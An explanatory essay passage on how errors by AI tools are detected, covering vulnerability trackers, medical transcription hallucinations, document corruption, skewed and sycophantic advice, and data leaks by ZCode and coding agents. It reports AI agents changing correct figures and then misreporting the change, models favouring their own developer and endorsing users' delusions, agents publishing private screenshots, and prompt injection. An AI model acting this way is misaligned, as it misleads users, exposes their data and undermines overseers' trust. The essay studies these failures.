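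Researchers can also start from known flaws. The Systems Software & Security Lab at Georgia Tech runs *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker of vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced. For each published security advisory, the tracker finds the change that fixed the flaw and uses the project's version history to find the earlier change that caused it. It then looks for signs of an AI tool, such as a credit in the programmer's message or a bot's email address. Finally, a language model checks whether the AI-written code caused the flaw.

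Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the tracker linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI, including 43 of high or critical severity. One was in a program called MyTube, where the code, like that of the invoice page, failed to check who was making a request, so someone who had not logged in could gain administrator powers by registering a passkey. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March. The rise could be due to more AI-written code or to more tools that mark the code they write as their own.

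The lab had scanned 46,831 advisories, so the 78 cases are about 0.17 per cent of the total. That figure is far from AI's true share, because the lab could trace only advisories that came with a fix, which were 24 per cent of the total, or roughly 11,200. The method also depends on AI tools leaving a mark. Some coding agents add a credit automatically, but code pasted in from a chatbot looks like the programmer's own.

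Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the confirmed cases are a lower bound and that people did not necessarily write the rest. Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, which appears to be largely AI-written but has lost most traces of it. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories, and the lab could confidently link only about 20 to AI. If AI wrote all the flawed code in OpenClaw, the tracker caught about 7 per cent of the cases. Other projects may keep more of their traces, so that rate can't be applied to them, but it shows how many cases the tracker can miss.

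People can fix a flaw without a mark showing which tool wrote the code, but they can't learn that one tool keeps making the same mistake, which its developer could otherwise correct for everyone. The tracker also covers only flaws that someone has found and published, so it is of little help with private software or with undiscovered flaws that an attacker could still exploit.

### AI reviewers can find old flaws

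Code is easier to check than almost anything else AI produces. A reviewer who suspects a flaw can attack a copy of the program and see whether the attack works. The code also stays the same until someone changes it, so a better reviewer can check it years later.

AI models are now among those better reviewers. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. People wrote both programs long before AI could help, so long-lived silent flaws are not new. If cheap AI review becomes routine, a flaw that an AI model writes today might last much less time than one a person wrote in 1999. Anthropic's experience with Claude Code's memory bug is consistent with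 this, since a newer model found the bug when the company re-ran its automated review on the change that caused it.

This only helps where somebody runs the review and acts on it. *Securing AI-Generated Code* summarises work by Ji and colleagues, who found that developers trust generated code too much and skip careful review. Attackers can use the same models to search any code they can obtain for flaws. A company has the advantage of searching before release, but a volunteer who maintains a small program may have no time to deal with the results.

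### Clinical notes and transcripts

A medical note can be checked against the conversation it summarises. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. About 1.5 per cent of the sentences in the notes contained something invented, and about 3.5 per cent of the transcript sentences contained something the notes should have included but left out. The clinicians rated 44 per cent of the inventions as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17 per cent of the omissions. There were far more omissions overall, so major omissions still outnumbered major inventions by more than three to one.

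Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that sells this kind of software. The averages also cover experiments with different prompts, and the better prompts produced fewer major errors than earlier studies had found in doctors' own notes.

Doctors' notes are a weak standard. In *How accurate is the medical record?*, Weiner and colleagues (2020) sent actors with hidden recorders to 36 doctors and compared the recordings with the notes. Across 105 visits, the doctors left out 455 findings and recorded 181 that never happened. Nine in ten notes had at least one error. An AI tool that leaves out one symptom in fifty may therefore produce better notes than the doctor did. Its omissions can still cause new harm if the doctor used to remember what the note left out and now relies on the AI's draft.

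Speech recognition can introduce errors before anyone summarises the transcript. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran thousands of short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper and found that about 1 per cent of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38 per cent were harmful, for example because they added violence. In one, Whisper turned a description of a boy and an umbrella into a description of someone who killed a number of people. A reader would probably question that sentence, but an invented dose of a real drug would look normal.

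The researchers found these errors because they had the audio. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that Nabla's medical transcription tool, which is based on Whisper, deleted the original recordings for data safety. Deletion protects patients if someone breaks into the system, but it also destroys the only complete record of what was said, so a doctor can check the transcript only against memory. Keeping recordings for a few weeks, or keeping a small sample for longer with patients' consent, would preserve some of the protection and leave time to look for errors.

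### Documents that change during editing

When someone asks an AI model to reorganise a document, unwanted changes are easy to miss among the requested ones, even though the person normally has the old version to compare. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured such changes without having people check every edit, by asking a model to make a change and then undo it. For example, the model split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then merged them back into one file in date order. A perfect editor would return the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error.

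Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields. Each run had ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. They wrote a separate scoring method for each field, so that a recipe lost many points if 200 grams of butter became 800 and none if it became 0.2 kilograms. By the end, scores had fallen by an average of 25 per cent for the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) and 50 per cent across all 19.

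About 80 per cent of the damage came from a few large errors, which each lowered the score by at least ten points in a single round trip. GPT-5.4 made an error of that size in the first round trip in 14 per cent of runs, and at some point in 55 per cent of them. A user who carefully checked the first two edits would therefore usually find nothing badly wrong and might reasonably stop checking. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it. An alteration such as a wrong figure is harder to notice than a missing page because the document still looks the same.

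When Laban and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5.4, compare the versions, its judgments matched their purpose-built scores only moderately well. Giving the editing models basic tools for running code and handling files made the results about six points worse on average.

Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models returning it without loss. Microsoft Research's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human oversight and notes that commercial products can add checks that reduce the damage. Newer models should also do better, since GPT-4o kept 14.7 per cent of the score and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5 per cent. The tests covered only AI models, so they don't show how accurate a ledger would be after a bookkeeper had split and merged it ten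 times.

A check also fails if it only confirms that the model made the requested change. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how agents respond when someone tells them that correct work contains a mistake. In one test, a finance worker pasted in a line claiming that the approved dollar-to-euro rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. According to the company's records, the approved rate was 0.92 and only the external treasury feed could show a later change. GPT-5.6-Sol nevertheless had a second agent change the rate, verified that nothing else in the file had changed, and told the user that the file now matched the "live Treasury snapshot". A customer owing $100,000 would then pay €88,000 instead of €92,000. GPT-5.6-Sol made destructive corrections of this kind in 35 per cent of its runs.

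### A false intelligence report

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report circulated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. According to Schuler's (2026) summary, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like any other.

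One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

The officials still had the intelligence that the analyst had given the chatbot, and they went back to it because boarding a Chinese ship is such a drastic step. If the chatbot had made the opposite mistake and described weapons parts as farm machinery, nobody would have planned an operation, and probably nobody would have looked again. The episode is therefore good evidence that people check before a drastic action, but weak evidence that they catch errors in intelligence generally. Schuler adds that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

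### How long each error lasts and what can be repaired

Hardly anyone has measured how long these errors go unnoticed, so the lags below are rough judgments.

| Output | Who has the reference | What usually exposes the error | Typical lag | What can still be repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that works wrongly | The programmer, who can run it | Tests or users | Minutes to weeks | Usually everything, if there are backups |
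| Code with a security flaw | Anyone with access who thinks to test for it | A reviewer or an attack | Months to years | The code, but not the secrecy of stolen data |
| Clinical note | The patient, and the doctor for a few days | The patient reads it, or falls ill | Months, or for ever | The note, if someone finds the error before treatment depends on it |
| Transcript | Whoever has the recording | Someone who was present reads it | Days, or for ever once the recording is gone | Everything with the recording; otherwise only what people remember |
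| Edited document | Whoever kept the original | A total that doesn't add up, or a customer's query | Until someone uses the altered part | The document, but perhaps not payments based on it |
| Intelligence report | Officials with access to the sources | A review before serious action | Days, if the action is drastic | Everything, until the military acts |

A correction also has to reach every copy of the record. A clinic can fix its own note in a minute, but a specialist, an insurer and another hospital may already have the old version. If one of them uses software to summarise the patient's history, the summary will also leave out the chest tightness, and the incomplete history will look more reliable because two records match.

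## Detect skewed advice that the people advised accept

Someone with a recording of a medical appointment can find a symptom that the summary left out. Advice is harder to check because many questions have more than one reasonable answer. A chatbot that recommends one of two sound pension funds has made no identifiable mistake. If it recommends the same fund to most people for a reason unrelated to their circumstances, the fault is only in the pattern of its answers, which a person can't see from the one answer they receive.

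### One answer reveals almost nothing

Suppose funds A and B are equally good. A fair adviser would recommend each half the time, but a skewed adviser recommends A 60 per cent of the time. When a customer gets a recommendation for A, that answer is only 1.2 times as likely to come from the skewed adviser as from a fair one. A customer who started out thinking there was a 50 per cent chance of a skew should now think there is about a 55 per cent chance.

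Asking the adviser 20 times does little to reveal the skew. A skewed adviser would recommend A about 12 times, but a fair one would recommend it at least that often in a quarter of such tests. In 200 queries, the skewed adviser would recommend A about 120 times, and a fair one would recommend it at least that many times in only about three tests in a thousand.

If the adviser's true share differs from one half by *d*, the number of queries needed is about

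*n* = 2 / *d*<sup>2</sup>

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the skew, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none.

| How often the adviser recommends A | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 200 |
| 55% | 800 |
| 52% | 5,000 |
| 51% | 20,000 |

Customers have no reason to ask the same question 200 times, but a tester can send a few hundred queries in an afternoon. Comparing outcomes can require tens of thousands of people, and a tester needs far fewer queries than that.

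If a million customers follow the skewed advice, 100,000 end up in A instead of B. They lose nothing if the funds are equal. The company that runs B loses a fifth of its customers and sees only disappointing sales. If A charges slightly higher fees, the customers lose too, but each loses so little that none is likely to complain.

Some skews are much larger and just as hard to see from one answer. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to choose among ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices, review counts and ingredients. One product had a real brand name and the other nine had invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. A shopper who asked once would have been recommended a well-known moisturiser and seen nothing unusual in that.

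The models may not have been wrong to prefer known brands, because a sensible shopper choosing among ten identical descriptions might also pick a brand they had heard of. The preference was also weak, since the models picked an invented brand half the time once its rating was about 0.075 stars higher. More worryingly, sellers could shift the recommendations just by changing their marketing copy. Appeals to authority, including made-up clinical evidence, helped an invented brand about as much as an extra 0.17 stars. Repeated queries can measure a preference like this, but somebody still has to decide what a fair adviser would have recommended.

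### Swap a detail that should not matter

Testers can often avoid that decision by asking the same question many times and changing only a detail that should not affect the answer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Value Leakage* to test whether models' own preferences affect their answers. They inferred those preferences, such as favouring the company that made the model, from what the models said or did.

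In one task, a group of friends asked the model to pick at random between two weekend activities, so the correct split was known. In separate conversations, the researchers had asked each model how much it liked each of 100 activities. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between these scores and how often it picked each activity was 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation fell to 0.14 when the model could flip a coin. When it could read a clock instead, the correlation was still 0.53, because the model often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

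In another task, models estimated quantities that users would struggle to check, such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. In half the queries the two causes were swapped. The threshold was the model's median answer when no bet was mentioned, so a model unaffected by the bet would favour the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured it about 90 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 had the smallest bias of the leading models, favouring the good cause 58 per cent of the time. Detecting a skew of that size takes about 300 queries by the formula above, and Betley and colleagues asked each model 1,800 times.

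The bets are artificial, but three other tasks were closer to ordinary use. In one, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years. Three Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was one of five others. On average, the probabilities were 2.3 percentage points lower for Opus 4.6, 3.2 for Opus 4.8 and 6.5 for Opus 4.7. The two GPT models did not favour OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more pessimistic when the user named Google.

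The models may have taken this as a question about whether that particular company was a good investment, in which case the name should matter. In a second forecasting task, the user asked how likely *any* company was to reach human-level AI with language models, and the company's name appeared only as a tag on a post criticising such models. Opus 4.7 still gave a probability about 3.2 points higher when the tag named Anthropic, which that explanation doesn't account for.

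In the last of these tasks, a user with an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer asked for research on how much interesting work matters. One paper argues that employees can reshape a job to make it more meaningful, which is a reason to accept the duller offer. Claude Fable 5 cited the paper in 50 per cent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15 per cent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The paper is real and relevant, so a user who checked the citation would have found nothing wrong.

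Across the two forecasting tasks, at most 1.7 per cent of any model's answers to users disclosed that its relationship with the company had skewed the estimate, and none of GPT's or Gemini's did. Claude's answers about the bubble often mentioned a conflict of interest, which is a useful warning, but readers could not tell from it whether the estimate was too high or too low. Reading the reasoning a model writes before answering is not a reliable way to find out either.

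These results don't rank models fairly. Betley and colleagues developed most of the tasks on Claude, so they were more likely to keep the ones on which Claude did badly. A model may also score well because it has no preference on the subject tested, but still let its preferences affect its answers on other subjects. The company biases were small, and newer models generally showed less bias.

Skew can be simple to fix when the tester knows which detail causes it. Betley and colleagues had coding agents choose the best of four answers labelled with the names of different models, although one model had written all four. The agents favoured those labelled with more capable models' names. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers, without the names, removed the bias.

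However, swapping a detail reveals only the biases that depend on that detail. If a model were too optimistic about every AI company, replacing Anthropic with OpenAI would not reveal the bias. The simple 50/50 test can also miss flattery, because an adviser who always backs the fund the customer already prefers might recommend A and B equally often overall. To detect flattery, the tester has to vary which fund the customer claims to prefer.

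### Users like some of the worst conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for flattery and related problems in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations. One model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on several four-level scales from none to severe.

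One scale measured whether a conversation could distort the user's view of reality. In severe cases, the chatbot invented information or endorsed a delusion. For example, some users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and the chatbot told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Severe cases made up 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1 per cent of those about software.

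The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases. The ratings also measure what a conversation *could* do to a user. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. Most of those users showed no regret and went on believing it, so they had no reason to complain.

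Low user ratings can help an operator find advice that people regret, but they are misleading about advice that people wrongly believe. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, and so did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average in some other cases, such as when people regretted sending a message that the chatbot wrote.

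The ratings covered whole conversations, so users may have liked something other than the distortion. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker answer. Flawed ratings also don't necessarily carry over into training. In a test with 360 artificial prompts, a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers are better neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged harmful answers.

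On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to the company's postmortem, it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

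Within days, users shared screenshots of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and applauding someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Users noticed quickly because the praise was ridiculous and they remembered how the chatbot had responded the week before.

Users get neither of those clues when the flattery is milder. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured it by counting the considerations that a chatbot raised for and against the option a user was leaning towards. When the chatbot was an ordinary one based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, 62 per cent of the considerations supported that option. That is about five for and three against, which looks like balanced advice. The average of 54 other models from eight companies was similar, with no clear trend over time. Withdrawing the April update ended the obvious flattery,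 but a milder form was still normal across the industry a year later.

### Whether flattering advice changes decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether this slant affected what people did. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 Americans a series of decisions drawn from 30 types, such as how much to invest in shares or give to a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. The chatbot was either the ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

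People with opposite leanings who used the ordinary chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had not used a chatbot. They also made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the study's results, 82 per cent expected a flattering chatbot to push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people have usually already thought of the reasons for their own view, so three opposing considerations may affect them more than five supporting ones, because more of the opposing ones are new. Flattery still had an effect. The more flattering chatbot raised supporting considerations 77 per cent of the time, and the views of people who used it ended up no closer together than those of people who had no chatbot.

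Participants also found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to contradict the ratings on Claude.ai. People may want something different when pricing a lottery ticket than when describing a quarrel with their partner. Or users may like the current amount of flattery but would dislike more.

A second experiment, in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), looked at generosity, where an adviser can easily supply excuses for keeping the money. Some of the 572 participants acted as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, after talking to GPT-5.5, talking to another participant or getting no advice. GPT-5.5 affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. Participants trusted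 the AI more and rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative.

Average donations were £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. This is reasonable evidence that AI and human advice had similar effects, but only weak evidence that AI advice had no effect, because the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about £10 (a third of the average donation) to a rise of about £1 compared with no advice.

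Maier and colleagues also found that repeated queries can misrepresent the advice people receive in conversation. When they asked GPT-5.5 directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 tries. In conversations with participants, it suggested giving about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers did. A tester who sent only the direct question would have predicted a strong push towards giving that participants didn't experience. The same method could also miss a bias that appears only in conversation.

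Advice changes some decisions. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people who reported medical training or experience answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, then read an analysis by one of eight AI models. They could then revise their answers, and changed 27.6 per cent of them. Accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent, but in 2.8 per cent of cases people switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

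Some of them did so even though the model's own answer was right. One participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing had no problem, then changed the answer after reading that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. The study had no comparison group that reviewed the questions a second time without the AI, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The AI's net effect was probably good, but an average would not show the people it misled. The researchers could count them only because the exam has an answer key.

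### Is it harm if nobody changes their mind?

If a user gets skewed advice but makes the same decision they would have made anyway, the AI has failed to give the even-handed advice the user was entitled to, but it hasn't harmed them. If this were what usually happened, skewed advice would hardly be worth looking for.

Neither experiment establishes that. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot changed decisions, apparently for the better on questions with a correct answer. They compared it with no chatbot, which is the right comparison for deciding whether people should use one. To learn whether the slant harms people, we'd need to compare the ordinary chatbot with a balanced one. When the slant grew from 62 to 77 per cent, the chatbot no longer brought decisions closer together and seemed to reduce errors by less, so a balanced one might well have helped more. If so, users were better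 off with the ordinary chatbot than with none, but its flattery made it less helpful, and they would have no way of noticing that.

The experiments also leave out the settings where skewed advice seems most likely to do harm:

- *A push in one fixed direction.* Conlon and Schwardmann's main measure was the gap between people with opposite leanings. A chatbot that moved everybody towards shares by the same amount would leave that gap unchanged. Betley and colleagues found biases of this kind, but did not test whether they changed what people did.
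- *Long use.* The AI conversations in both experiments took only a few minutes. Many of the severe cases on Claude.ai ran to dozens of exchanges, with the user's beliefs becoming more elaborate as the chatbot agreed with each one.
- *People in distress.* At a rate of one conversation in 1,300, even the 10,000 chats in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment would include only about eight severe cases, and participants were discussing set tasks rather than their own troubles.
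- *Decisions without a person.* An agent that grades answers or shortlists suppliers makes the choice itself, so nobody's independent judgement can offset the skew.

I think mild flattery about everyday decisions is probably a minor harm, and the two experiments are good reasons to worry about it less. They are much weaker evidence about an adviser that favours its maker or agrees with a delusion.

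### A health score that favoured the wrong patients

Software made skewed decisions without a person's involvement before chatbots existed. Many American hospitals have used software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically identified those in the top 3 per cent for the programme.

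The researchers compared the scores with patients' actual health, using diagnoses, laboratory results and other records. At the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same help. Choosing patients by their health instead would have raised the share of automatically identified patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

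The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, the hospital spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, so the software gave them lower scores. No patient who was left out could have noticed this, because patients could not see each other's scores or medical records.

Two sensible checks would also have missed the bias. The software did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's recorded race would have left the score the same. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, so comparing them with actual costs would not have revealed the bias either. The hospital wanted to know who needed help, and the bias appeared only when somebody compared the scores with that need.

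The software's maker confirmed the result in its own national data. Working with the researchers, it tried predicting a combination of health and cost instead, which reduced the disparity by 84 per cent. The original comparison was possible because the hospital kept the scores and the health records of the same people. A similar check on the pension adviser would require a record of which fund each customer was told to buy and how much they later had to retire on. A bank might have both, but the company behind a general-purpose chatbot would normally have only the advice.

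## Trace data leaks that leave the user's work undisturbed

Testers can look for skewed advice in the pattern of an AI tool's answers, but a tool can leak data while answering correctly. Copying a file leaves the original intact. If a coding agent fixes a login page and also sends the whole project to a stranger, the login page works as well as it would have without the leak.

Any harm from a leak comes later and somewhere else. If a thief uses a copied password to get into a company's customer records, the company may notice the break-in. But if the same password was also on four laptops, in an old email and in a contractor's notes, the company can't tell from the break-in which copy the thief had. Some misuse doesn't look like theft, such as when a rival who has read the company's price list bids slightly lower. If nobody ever opens the copy, the leak is still a failure, but it harms no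 one.

Leaks from AI tools differ in who knows about the copy:

- *The vendor's software sends it.* Somebody at the vendor built the transfer and knows about it, even if users don't.
- *An agent makes a mistake.* The agent puts data in the wrong place while doing its task. Perhaps nobody knows, but the copy may be somewhere public.
- *An attacker hides instructions in content.* An AI model reads an email or web page and obeys commands that somebody planted there, which security researchers call prompt injection. The attacker knows and has every reason to keep quiet.

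### Whole projects in ZCode's upload folder

ZCode is a desktop coding tool from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly named Zhipu. In September 2026, a programmer who blogs as ferstar was clearing space on a laptop and noticed that ZCode's folder took up more than 700 MB. Ferstar had been recommending the tool to other programmers the evening before, according to *比Grok Build、Cursor 都狠？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

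The folder contained a 313 MB encrypted archive. According to *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026), a status file beside it showed that ZCode had packed up a commercial project and had tried and failed to upload it 564 times. By taking the program apart, ferstar worked out that ZCode was designed to ask Z.ai's server for permission and an encryption key, pack and encrypt the project on the laptop, and then send it to Z.ai's storage at Alibaba Cloud. That key could only encrypt the archive, and Z.ai kept the key needed to decrypt it, so ferstar couldn't open the archive even though it was on the laptop.

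A readable list of the archive's contents showed 42,411 files. Current code and documents made up 13.4 per cent of the archive by size. The rest was the project's Git directory, where the version-control program Git stores earlier versions of the project's files. Stan (2026), in *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded*, points out that a Git history keeps old passwords, abandoned work and the names of internal servers. ZCode had filters to leave out password files, but they did not apply to the Git directory, according to 虎嗅网's *智谱ZCode传包风波，那些没回答的事* (2026).

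The archive could be found only because its upload kept failing. A successful upload would probably have left just a small status record, which nobody looking for disk space would notice.

Router logs showed that the large archive never left the local network, although Stan wrote in the article's summary line that ZCode uploaded it. ZCode did upload a much smaller snapshot of about 15 KB, which held 538 files from a project that was already public. Another developer, Feng Ruohang, repeated the examination on a different computer and found that the server had accepted at least one snapshot (at least three, according to Stan). These examinations are good evidence that the upload system worked, but they did not establish that anyone's private code reached Z.ai.

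Turning off "experience optimisation" and "repository snapshot indexing" in ZCode's settings didn't stop the packing or the uploading. From the code of version 3.12.3, ferstar concluded that the first setting controlled only whether Z.ai could use the data for training, and the second only whether the server indexed the snapshots it received. Deleting the archive didn't help either. ZCode built a new one about half an hour later, and the failure count rose to 565. The privacy policy mentioned code that users submitted in conversation, but not copies of whole projects.

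### What Z.ai said and what outsiders could check

Z.ai apologised on 18 September, the day ferstar's post appeared. 凤凰网's *智谱ZCode就代码库数据上传致歉* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, gives the company's explanation. A code-indexing feature helped users restore earlier versions and could also generate a wiki describing the project. Generating the wiki in the cloud could trigger an upload, but the company said it destroyed the uploaded data as soon as the wiki was ready. The feature affected some users because it was on by default when it launched.

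Part of this explanation fits what ferstar found. A server has to read a project to write pages about it, so it needs a key. The key arrangement shows that Z.ai could read the archives, but not that it had a hidden purpose, as ferstar argued. The explanation fits less well with the snapshots that ZCode took before each prompt, whether or not anyone wanted a wiki. One session's log recorded up to 62 snapshots. Feng's reading of the code suggests that the server could accept or refuse each upload, so 62 snapshots need not mean 62 uploads.

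Z.ai also did not explain why it needed the Git history, which the wiki does not use, according to ZCode's documentation. Release notes from 16 September mentioned reducing the memory used by snapshot uploads, so engineers were evidently maintaining the uploads as a normal function. 虎嗅网 concludes that careless engineering and an aggressive product decision fit the evidence better than a plan to collect training data. That seems right, though nothing public settles it. The histories would be valuable for training models, since they record how and why programmers changed their code, but someone collecting training data would have little use for hundreds of megabytes of cached images and other large files.

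Version 3.14.0 removed the wiki feature and the upload code. When ferstar checked it, the code was gone and the server no longer granted permission to upload. On 21 September, Z.ai apologised again, published ZCode's source code and said that it had kept none of the data and never trained on it. According to 凤凰网's *被质疑“偷传代码”后，智谱ZCode官宣开源* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, found no data in the storage area, and the security company NSFOCUS confirmed that Z.ai had deleted the area and everything in it.

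These checks are good evidence that the uploads have stopped, but much weaker evidence about what happened to the earlier ones. An empty storage area looks the same whether Z.ai destroyed each upload within minutes, deleted everything after ferstar's post, or copied some of it elsewhere first. An auditor would need the server's access logs, its backups and a record of every use of the key to tell which happened. TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) reported on 24 September that neither the full audit reports nor any information about past access or decryption had been published.

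*Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026) reports that the published source code came with only two entries in its change history, so nobody can use it to trace when the uploads began or how they changed. People who kept an old copy of the program can still examine that version, but not what the server did with the files. Even if Z.ai has told the whole truth, it may be unable to prove that no copy of the uploaded files survives.

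The most serious claim comes from a customer, Taiyuan Chengming Technology. In a letter to Z.ai, the five-month-old company alleged that ZCode had uploaded material that might include its source code, database passwords and employees' personal information. It also asked whether the data had gone abroad, because some of ZCode's requests pointed to a company in Singapore. Chengming said it had done its own forensic work. 虎嗅网 reported on 20 September that Z.ai had not yet responded publicly. Chengming also questioned Z.ai's claim to have fixed the problem, saying it had detected uploads in the early hours of 18 September. But Z.ai did not announce the fix until 5.44 that afternoon, so the uploads may have happened before the fix.

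Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, had this problem before ZCode did. In July 2026, a security researcher known as cereblab recorded its network traffic and found it uploading entire projects to Google's cloud storage. 虎嗅网 reports that the uploads included unredacted passwords and files the user had told the AI not to read. Turning off the setting for improving xAI's models did not stop the uploads. xAI then switched them off, and Elon Musk promised to delete the data, but outsiders cannot confirm the deletion either.

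### Screenshots that agents made public

Coding agents have also leaked data without anyone building a system to collect it. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published on 29 September 2026, describes more than 13,000 internal images that agents had posted publicly on GitHub, the site where many companies keep their code. The images came from developers at more than 300 organisations. Corvin (2026) gives the number as 343 in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*.

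In each case that Glow investigated, a developer changed how a screen looked and asked an agent to attach before-and-after pictures for colleagues to review. Until 1 September, GitHub's command-line tool, which agents use, could not attach images to a review. Pictures saved in the company's private repository, its restricted folder of code, did not display properly. So the agents created public repositories and linked to the pictures there. The reviewers could then see the pictures, but the pictures were also visible to the public.

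At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent published a utility company's billing records in this way. At a software company, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a *skill*, a file of instructions that agents load and follow, and then published over a thousand screenshots and recordings. Agents that saved the method may keep using it even though GitHub has since removed the obstacle.

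The companies' security teams had little chance of seeing this. In 93 per cent of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so an audit of the company's GitHub account would have missed them. Glow adds that security scanners read text but not the contents of images.

Glow gives few dates, so it is unclear how long most of the images were public. Agents at the software company started in early July, and Glow began notifying organisations on 9 September. If the company's images stayed up until then, they were public for about two months. The billing records were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

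Glow sells software that it says can stop agents from doing this, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Glow has not published how it found or counted the images, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026). Markovic (2026) notes in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that Glow also did not name the organisations. Outsiders therefore can't check the totals. The average is about 40 images per organisation, but the software company alone accounts for a large share, so a typical organisation probably had fewer.

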